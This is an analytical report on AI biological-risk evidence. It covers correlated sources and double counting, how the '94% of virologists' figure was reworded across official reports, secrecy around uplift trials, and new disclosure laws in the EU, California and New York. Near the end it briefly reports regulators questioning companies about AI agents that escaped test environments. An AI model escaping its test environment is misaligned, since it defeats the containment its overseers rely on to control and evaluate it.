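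Here $n$ is the number of sources and $r$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the sources make the same error. If each estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of how widely its errors spread), the average of $n$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of the average rises to $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)r)/n$. The formula gives the effective number, which is how many independent estimates would produce an equally precise average.

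| Number of reports | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Five reports with a correlation of $r = 0.8$ count as about 1.2 independent ones, and 20 such reports count for barely more. The effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 here. One new study by a separate team using a different method would add nearly a whole source, more than any number of further reports of the same kind.

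As a rough guide, the combined strength of several reports is the strength of one report raised to the power of the effective number. If five reports each triple the odds and have a correlation of 0.8, together they multiply the odds by $3^{1.19}$, or about 3.7. That moves the 10% belief to 29%, whereas five independent reports would move it to 96%.

Nobody can measure $r$ for a set of government reports, so a reader has to guess it. The formula also assumes that every pair of sources is equally correlated. It makes sense to try several values of $r$ and see whether the conclusion still holds. A news article that repeats a paper has a correlation of 1 with it. Two teams that put the same questions to different models might have a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7, and teams that use their own questions and experts might have a lower one.

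The strength of each source matters as much as the number of sources. A cannot-rule-out finding is weak evidence of danger, because companies can reach it for harmless models too. In an invented example, a company would report this finding for 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones, so each finding multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. Three completely independent findings would raise the 10% belief to 27%, while a single report that triples the odds would raise it to 25%.

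### "94% of virologists"

One of the most repeated figures in the debate comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)*, 2025). To get a question right, a person must pick out every true statement from a list and no false ones. This strict marking is one reason experts averaged only 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialist areas.

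OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, so it got more than half the questions wrong. Götting and colleagues also compared the model with experts on the experts' own questions, and it did better than 94% of them. That percentage depends on which experts took part. In a group of 50, for example, 94% would be 47 people, and replacing two of those 47 with experts who beat o3 would cut the figure to 90%.

Official reports soon repeated the figure. An early example is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. The figure then appeared in October in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), and in the full report the following February. Others took it from these documents. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI, repeats it from the February report,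 and Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms* is an extract from a news article about the California report.

| Document | Wording | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" | At what |
| Slashdot, June 2025 | "reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists on a key evaluation" | Which evaluation |
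| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | "better than 94% of tested subject experts" | That the result was for one model, not "current language models" |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | "able to outperform 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols" | That these were the experts who took one written test |
| BISI | "outperforms 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols" | The same |

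These five documents all rely on one measurement. The loosest wording is also one of the earliest, so the wording did not become steadily less careful over time. The sentence in the California report could mean that o3 is a better virologist than 94% of virologists. The news extract is more careful because it at least mentions an evaluation. In October, Bengio and colleagues kept the useful word "tested", but it was gone by February.

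None of the five documents discusses how Götting and colleagues chose and scored the experts, and the differences in wording suggest that the writers were passing on a striking result without checking it. The repeated citations therefore probably don't amount to independent reviews of the study.

Several other pieces of evidence depend on the same test. Anthropic gave it to Claude Opus 4, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what would follow if AI matched a top team of virologists on it. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare novices with experts. They report an expert score of 22.2%, which is so close to 22.1% that it probably comes from the same people's answers.

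Each new model's score on the test is a new measurement, but it is compared with the same expert scores. If the experts were rushed or poorly motivated, the same error affects every comparison with them, including the 94% figure and the finding that novices beat specialists.

The reference list in the February report can also make sources look more independent than they are. Next to the test, Bengio and colleagues list *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*. Its author, Lennart Justen, is one of the nine people who wrote the paper on the test, and part of his evidence comes from a text-only version of the same questions.

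They also cite the test for the claim that AI gives substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone. It is the only one of the three references for that claim without an asterisk. But Götting and colleagues compared a model working by itself with experts who had the internet, and did not test whether a model helped anyone, so the evidence for that claim comes from Anthropic and OpenAI.

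### "Could not rule out"

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was "unable to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards" for Claude Opus 4. A month later, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the company "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". Read literally, this means that the model might not need the safeguards, when Anthropic's concern was that it might. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, but anyone who copies the sentence alone will pass on the mistake.

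In Slashdot's extract, the company "said" that its new models might be capable of "helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic". The California report's sentence about Claude Opus 4 mentions neither terrorists nor a pandemic.

The next change concerns who did the testing. In the February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the companies could not rule out that their models would help novices. According to the PR Newswire release about the report, "pre-deployment testing" could not rule this out. That wording is not false, but it no longer tells readers that the companies tested their own products. In a comparison of company thresholds from July 2026, Anterola and colleagues list Anthropic's lower biological threshold as "Declared crossed (provisionally, precautionary)" for Claude Opus 4. The entry is fair with the words in brackets, but if someone drops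 them, a company's statement that it could not rule out a risk will read as a declaration that the threshold was crossed.

Some official publications omit the finding. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026) gives cyber attacks as its example of malicious use and does not mention biology.

All these versions trace back to companies' tests of their own models. The five company documents behind the February report's finding concern different models, but they are not fully independent, because the companies had similar attackers in mind and similar reasons for caution. If the correlation between them were 0.5, they would count as about 1.7 independent sources.

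Even the companies' apparent agreement about a threshold is partly just shared wording. Anterola and colleagues compared the three definitions and found that all of them describe help for people with modest skills or resources, but that the agreement is only in the text. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a model could count as helpful to novices even if it were no better than the chatbots and search engines of 2025. Google DeepMind refers to extra harm "at severe scale". Anthropic has written of its lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". None of the three companies can rule out crossing its threshold, but because the thresholds differ, these conclusions are not equivalent.

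### From the California report to a state law

The California report matters here because legislators and campaigners treated it as an authority on biological risk. Its central claim on the subject is that evidence of AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from novices "has grown", even since the draft of March 2025. Bommasani and colleagues cite six references for this claim, but fewer than six bear on it.

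- An OpenAI report and Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet both date from February 2025, before the draft.
- The passage they quote from Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns cyber attacks.
- OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, the Virology Capabilities Test and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 do concern biology and did come out after the draft.

Two of the remaining three are company documents, and two of the three concern o3. Bommasani and colleagues are open about the companies' role. Their next sentence begins "Frontier AI companies' own reporting", and elsewhere in the report they recommend outside checks on companies' claims.

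Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 others reviewed the draft, which also received public feedback in more than 60 submissions. Bommasani and colleagues added the paragraphs of new evidence afterwards, so neither the review nor the public feedback counts as support for the sentence about growing evidence.

The California report is also not independent of the International AI Safety Report. Bommasani and colleagues write that they "build directly upon" the January 2025 edition for their account of AI's abilities and risks. Four people who worked on the California report, Rishi Bommasani, Deborah Raji, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, also co-wrote that edition, as did three of the California report's reviewers, including Bengio. Bommasani and Anka Reuel, another of the California report's writers, also worked on the sceptical paper by Peppin and colleagues, so the overlap does not all favour alarm.

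Bommasani and colleagues summarised the international report as finding "unclear but growing evidence" for several risks, including biological attacks. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 53 before the working group's final report came out, amended the bill in July 2025 to require the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. In a California Legislature analysis of the bill, his office credited the working group with emphasising "the growing evidence for risk of severe harm". This wording omitted "unclear" and did not mention that the group was summarising another report.

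Quoting a sentence exactly does not prevent double counting. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener's office wrote that "AI companies and researchers" acknowledge the dangers, and quoted the California report in support. To its credit, the office added in brackets that the companies included OpenAI and Anthropic. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, does the same in the national debate. It first cites the companies' statements that their systems may be dangerous, then cites the California report as a further authority. Both documents present the companies and the researchers as two sources, although on biology the researchers relied heavily on the companies.

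In the debate over the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) drew on a different source. Its passage on biological weapons relied on the MIT classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, not the 94% figure or the company cards, and said that chatbots might help untrained people "at least in theory". The UK government had cited the same exercise in 2023, so both governments drew on a single university class.

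The law that followed includes little of this. In the law's opening findings, the California Legislature credits the working group only with recommending "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, but excludes information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. This exclusion is roughly the comparison with a baseline that uplift trials make.

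### Looking for circles

These chains show common sources and altered wording, but none is circular. For a chain to be circular, a company would have to cite, as evidence about its own models, a government warning that had come from the company itself.

The citations come closest to being circular on chemical weapons. Anthropic relies partly on AISI's analysis of chemical risk, Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's card on that subject, and their report's secretariat sits in AISI. But they cite the card only to show that companies have tested chemical risks less, so the citation is not circular. If a later edition cited a company's verdict on chemical risk as confirmation of AISI's, it would count AISI twice.

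Secret material could hide a real circle, for instance if Anthropic's unnamed "intelligence partners" include government agencies. Outsiders can't draw those arrows.

Company reports helped make the case for SB 53, which requires companies to publish more reports. Anthropic, whose reports were part of that evidence, also supported the bill. New tests still produce new evidence, but the number of company documents about catastrophic risk will grow whether or not the risk does.

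Circular sourcing could happen more easily with definitions than with facts. The law requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Officials who write a standard may borrow the wording of the companies' thresholds. The companies could then cite that standard as support for their thresholds, without anyone having tested whether the thresholds were set at the right level.

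### Where separate teams agree and disagree

The same method can show that a claim has more support than a sceptic expects. Several teams outside the chains above have used their own questions, participants and graders.

| Claim | Teams with separate measurements | What they share | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models outscore specialists on written laboratory questions | Götting and colleagues; AISI | Written tests, and models from a few companies | Yes |
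| People with a model write better biological plans or protocols | Anthropic; AISI; Gupta and colleagues at Amazon | Written work; AI companies ran two of the three | Mostly; Gupta and colleagues confirmed no material gain for biology |
| Novices with a model complete more laboratory work | Hong and colleagues; Romero-Severson and colleagues | Harmless tasks, and some help from AI companies | Yes, in that neither found a clear gain |

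The best-supported claim is that models do well on written questions. AISI used its own private questions and experts and also found models well ahead of the experts, so a mistake in how Götting and colleagues chose their experts could not have affected that result. Both teams may have made the same kind of mistake, such as giving experts too little reason to try hard, so a correlation of 0.3 might be reasonable. The two would then count as about 1.5 sources, while the five documents that repeat the 94% together count as one.

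Disagreement can be evidence that sources are independent, because documents copied from one another rarely conflict. Gupta and colleagues, for example, did not confirm the gain in biological planning that Anthropic had found. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold, while OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its own in April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. The models and thresholds differ, so neither pair of findings is contradictory, but the findings do show that the companies are not simply repeating a shared position.

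The two laboratory trials are largely separate, since different researchers ran them in different places, with different tasks and participants. But the formula for the effective number assumes sources of equal quality, and the ten people in Romero-Severson and colleagues' trial add very little to the 153 in the other. Both trials also used models that were old by late 2026, so if newer models help beginners much more, neither trial would show it.

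AISI's statement that novices "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks with a model might rest on a third measurement, and that result might point the other way. Until AISI publishes its numbers, the evidence behind the statement is unknown.

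## Secrecy, outside review and acting on evidence the public cannot see

Outsiders have to take some evidence on trust, including AISI's unpublished laboratory studies. Evaluators may withhold results for several reasons, and a good reason to withhold one detail of a study may not apply to another.

### Why evidence stays secret

Some details are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. In an uplift trial, the hazard comes mostly from specifics, such as the model's answers to participants and the steps where people without the model failed. The overall result is much less hazardous, because learning that AI doubled a success rate might encourage an attacker but wouldn't show them what to do.

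Weapons treaties and national security laws prevent some studies. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers who study how AI could help with weapons development, or who publish the results, could inadvertently break these laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, which is another reason they often use proxy tasks. If an institute has published nothing about real weapons work, it may be because nobody has done the experiment.

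Bengio and colleagues say that much of the data on states' own use of AI is classified. Governments classify information largely to protect how they got it, which can justify hiding how an agency learned about a foreign laboratory. It is a weaker reason for hiding how well volunteers did in a test with an ordinary chatbot, unless the test drew on secret knowledge of weapons.

A company can report how many biologists took part in a trial and how it recruited them without revealing trade secrets, such as how it trained a model, or violating the privacy it owes its customers.

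Evaluators also keep test questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data. This reason no longer applies once a test is retired, so the evaluator could then publish the old questions if they are not themselves hazardous.

| Reason for secrecy | Details it covers | Details it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazards | Models' answers; the steps where help mattered most | Overall success rates; group sizes; participants' training |
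| Treaties and security law | Experiments on real weapons | Trials on harmless proxy tasks |
| Classification | Sources and methods; findings about foreign programmes | How confident the agency is; the general kind of source |
| Commercial confidentiality | Training methods; customers' messages | Which released model the company tested, and with which safeguards |
| Protecting test questions | Questions and answers | Number and type of questions; experts' scores; how graders marked |

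Sample size is the clearest example of a fact that evaluators could publish safely. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) lists four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Three gave the number of participants. The fourth, Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, reported "minor uplift" but gave neither the number of participants nor their expertise.

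To see what a reader loses, suppose a company reports that its model doubled people's success rate. The uncertainty in that ratio is

$$SE(\ln RR) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

where $a$ of $n_1$ people succeeded with the model and $c$ of $n_0$ succeeded without it. If the counts were 4 of 10 and 2 of 10, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 8.6, so the model might even have halved the success rate. If they were 40 of 100 and 20 of 100, it runs from 1.3 to 3.2, and the model very probably helped. A reader needs only these four numbers to distinguish the two cases, and an attacker would learn no biology from them.

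Some numbers become hazardous when combined, such as each model's success rate at every step of a dangerous process. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing only the overall rates. It can also state how many tests it ran and how many it left out of the report, since a reader who sees four results will otherwise assume there were only four.

### The dispute over acting now

Governments have to decide what to do before most of this evidence is public, and often before it exists. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the costs on both sides and make no policy recommendations, so people who cite the dilemma as an argument for acting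 now go further than they do.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, recommends that companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and that government bodies check it, so that later laws can rest on better information. The report presents California's SB 53 as a first attempt at this. Its use of the phrase "evidence dilemma" is not independent support for the idea, because Singer and Stephen Clare worked on both reports.

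Peppin and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, argued in late 2024 that existing accounts of how AI would raise biological risk were not sound and that the tests of those accounts were not robust. They found no study that showed a statistically significant gain from using a chatbot over the internet, and no study that connected better information with the later stages of an attack, such as making and releasing an organism. They wanted governments to work on better threat models and tests rather than require companies to run tests of doubtful validity.

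By some estimates, only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials to carry out such work. That small number shows how high the barriers are, but it can also support acting early. If AI gave the same ability to 1 in 100,000 of the world's roughly 6 billion adults, the number would triple. Whether AI can do that depends largely on laboratory skill.

The two sides agree more than their titles and summaries suggest. Peppin and colleagues write that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible", and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds. They mainly disagree about what to do while the uncertainty lasts.

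Several parts of the sceptical case are now weaker. Later studies found gains on written or computer tasks, and Brent and McKelvey have challenged the weight that officials give to tacit knowledge. But Peppin and colleagues' main complaint still stands, because nobody has measured how much such gains help someone produce a finished weapon.

The graders' history makes it less likely that the results changed because different people were marking the work. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four studies that Peppin and colleagues list, and Deloitte, which bought Gryphon in April 2024, later graded the trial in which Claude Opus 4 did well. If many of the same specialists did the marking, newer models or different tasks explain the change better than a shift in the graders' attitude.

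Some sceptics also have commercial interests. Four of the 13 people who wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* worked for Cohere, its research arm or Mistral AI, companies that develop language models and would have to comply with new rules. The other nine came from universities and a research institute, so these ties are a reason to read the argument carefully but not to discard it.

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" raise the same question about AI in general. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani, who had co-written the sceptical paper, argued with other academics in *Science* that policy should draw on scientific evidence and also help to produce it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that too high a standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. They noted that demands for more evidence had helped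 to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels, and argued that regulation should start by making risks easier to identify and study. Casper also co-wrote the paper with Peppin, so a person can find the evidence on biology weak and still not consider that a good reason to wait.

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because tobacco companies denied that their products were harmful, while some leading AI companies publish warnings about their own models. The comparison better fits AI companies that publish nothing about biology.

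cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports another rule, suggested by Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She said that companies' most dramatic warnings might partly be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Applying this rule to biology would be a mistake. The companies have mostly reported that they could not rule out a danger, and if a government banned models on that basis, companies would have a strong reason to run fewer tests or word their findings more vaguely.

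### Cheap safeguards and costly restrictions

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it wants to do with it. Let $p$ be the chance that a model would give attackers serious help, $H$ the expected harm if it does, $e$ the share of that harm a measure would prevent and $C$ the cost of the measure. The measure is worth its cost when $p$ is higher than

$$p^* = \frac{C}{e \times H}$$

The figures in this table are invented, with $H$ set at $10 billion a year.

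| Measure | Cost per year | Share of harm prevented | Worth it if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous biology questions | $50 million | 50% | 1% |
| Checking who may use the strongest biology features | $300 million | 60% | 5% |
| Keeping the model off the market | $3 billion | 90% | 33% |

A finding that danger cannot be ruled out might leave a careful reader with a 10% estimate of its probability. That is high enough to justify the filters and the user checks but far too low to justify the ban. Two independent reports that each triple the odds of danger would raise the estimate to 50%, which would justify the ban, but two reports that repeat one study would raise it only to 25%. Counting sources properly therefore matters most for burdensome restrictions.

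$H$ is the weak point of this calculation because forecasters disagree widely about the risk, as Parry and colleagues found. If the expected harm were $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the filters would need a $p$ of 10% and the ban would never be worth its cost. The share of harm prevented is also uncertain. Filters on one company's model prevent less harm if an attacker can download an equally good one.

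Whether a decision can be undone also matters. A company can loosen a filter that blocks too much, but releasing a model for download is close to permanent. That is a reason to ask for stronger evidence of safety before such a release than before an ordinary one.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study that judged 23% of the highest-performing biological design tools to have high potential for misuse, and found that 61.5% of these, or about one in seven of the highest-performing tools, were fully open source. Restricting access to these open-source tools would hamper the scientists who use them and would not affect the copies people already have. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools, so there is plenty of room to try less disruptive measures first.

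In August 2026, RAND set out nine measures, according to Owens (2026) in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. They include managing access to information, making materials harder to get and detecting signs of misuse. Steph Guerra, the lead author, said that AI had "luckily" not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds in biology. She was more concerned about open tools and data than about those drug companies keep private. Because restricting open data could slow medical research, she proposed tiered access, in which legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive datasets.

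Some measures can be justified without evidence about AI. Bengio and colleagues list better protection against infections spreading indoors, antiviral drugs that work on many viruses, and safer laboratories. These would help in a natural epidemic or after an accident, so a government that doubts chatbots increase biological risk could still have good reason to pay for them.

### Letting someone else check

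Evidence that the public can't see may still be available to someone outside the organisation that produced it. Several arrangements allow this, and they suit different kinds of secret.

Cleared reviewers are outsiders who are allowed to read classified material and then state publicly whether it supports the official conclusion. They are well suited to checking claims about foreign programmes or terrorists. As the Iraq estimate showed, they need to see the original reports as well as the finished assessment. They cannot explain their reasons in full, so the public has to rely on their record and independence. Many good virologists have no clearance, which further narrows the choice of reviewers.

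Third-party testers are the best check on a company's biological claims because they work with the model itself and can repeat a measurement instead of reading about it. The value of their tests depends largely on which version they get, how long they have it, whether the safeguards are off, and whether they may publish without the company's approval.

A tester that relies on companies' goodwill may get no access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that, before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a cyber security model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos. A regulator in the Commission's position learns most about the companies most willing to give it access, which may not be the ones it should worry about.

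Another problem is that a company that chooses and pays its testers can avoid strict ones. California has passed two relevant laws, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, but neither law guarantees that an auditor will know virology.

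Embedded evaluators work inside a company while employed by another organisation. They can see things a visiting tester cannot, such as the company's unpublished tests or a threshold it changed shortly before a release. But they rely on the company's cooperation every day, and some may hope to work there later. Such moves are common in this field. Of the people who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI and a third now works for California's Office of Emergency Services.

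A company's own employees can also expose a misleading claim. The European Commission has launched a tool that lets them report possible violations confidentially, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, and SB 53 requires protections for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a biology result was worse than the published account can tell a regulator without making hazardous information public.

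Trials on harmless proxy tasks need the least secrecy. If researchers register their main comparison in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, they can't later pick whichever result looks best. A government could fund the same trial for each new generation of models and publish the full results. Comparing the results would show whether models are helping beginners more over time, which no published study can yet show.

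Graded publication gives different readers different versions of the same evidence. The public might see a trial's design, group sizes and overall results, while approved researchers also see the task descriptions and a regulator sees everything. Whoever decides what each group sees could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous. Requiring the public version to describe what was left out, and why, makes this harder.

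### Who sees the evidence under the new rules

By December 2026, several governments had passed laws requiring some form of disclosure. The table shows who would see evidence about biological risk under each set of rules.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | The public | A regulator | An outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | What the company or the Commission decides to publish | Can demand documents and run its own evaluations | Experts whom companies must use for very capable models |
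| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Reports of critical incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Frameworks, and reports on new models with evaluation results | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incidents within 72 hours | A new state centre will help review frameworks |
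| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts in 2027, with audits from 2028 | Safety frameworks, much as in California | Incident reports | An independent auditor |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | No right to see anything | No right to see anything | An outside auditor |

The EU's regulator has the strongest powers. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

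The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq, the more than 30 companies mentioned in news coverage received questions about copyright and training data. Separate requests, to companies the Commission did not officially name, covered safety, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Virkkunen later said that the largest companies had replied and that the office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

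On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, not about biology. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, even though companies must report them. She has also said that the current risks are mainly in cyber security and has described biological weapons as a more serious possibility for the future. There is a legal duty to assess biological risk, but the questions the Commission has described publicly do not focus on it.

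In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has begun building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on companies' information, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it uses them for biology, the results could be a new independent measurement, provided the test questions don't come from the companies or AISI.

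California gives the public more to read than the EU does, but the companies write it. SB 53 lets a company remove details to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version. Readers can therefore check whether the stated reason fits the missing detail. For example, public safety is a much better reason for removing a protocol than for removing the number of participants.

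SB 813 and AB 1405 are already law, and Governor Gavin Newsom wants to go further. He issued an executive order in September, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), and a state report followed on 18 November. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The legislature would have to act on most of these recommendations before companies had to comply.

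New York's rules are the most specific about timing. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model, and the largest companies must include the results of their risk evaluations, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). "Results" could mean a full table or a single sentence, so the law's usefulness for checking biological claims will depend on how much detail the state accepts. The largest companies must also send DIGIT, the state regulator, a summary of the risks from using their models internally. DIGIT's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

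The internal summaries cover a period that outsiders otherwise know little about. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and during that time an employee or someone who stole the model could misuse it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then compare the companies' claims, but the public would still not see the reports.

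New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU. New York has also opened a $55 million research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If the centre has its own biologists, they could ask much better questions than an office that only receives documents.

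Illinois has chosen independent audits. An auditor can ask to see the records behind a summary, which the public in California and New York cannot do. But a compliance audit mainly checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework. If the framework sets a lenient threshold for biological risk or relies on a poor test, a company could pass the audit even if its conclusion about the model was wrong.

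The White House accord is less demanding. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that leading technology companies had signed it as a way to police themselves. It provides for internal controls and an external auditor but has no legal force. A signatory that refused to show the auditor its biology tests would face no penalty under the accord.
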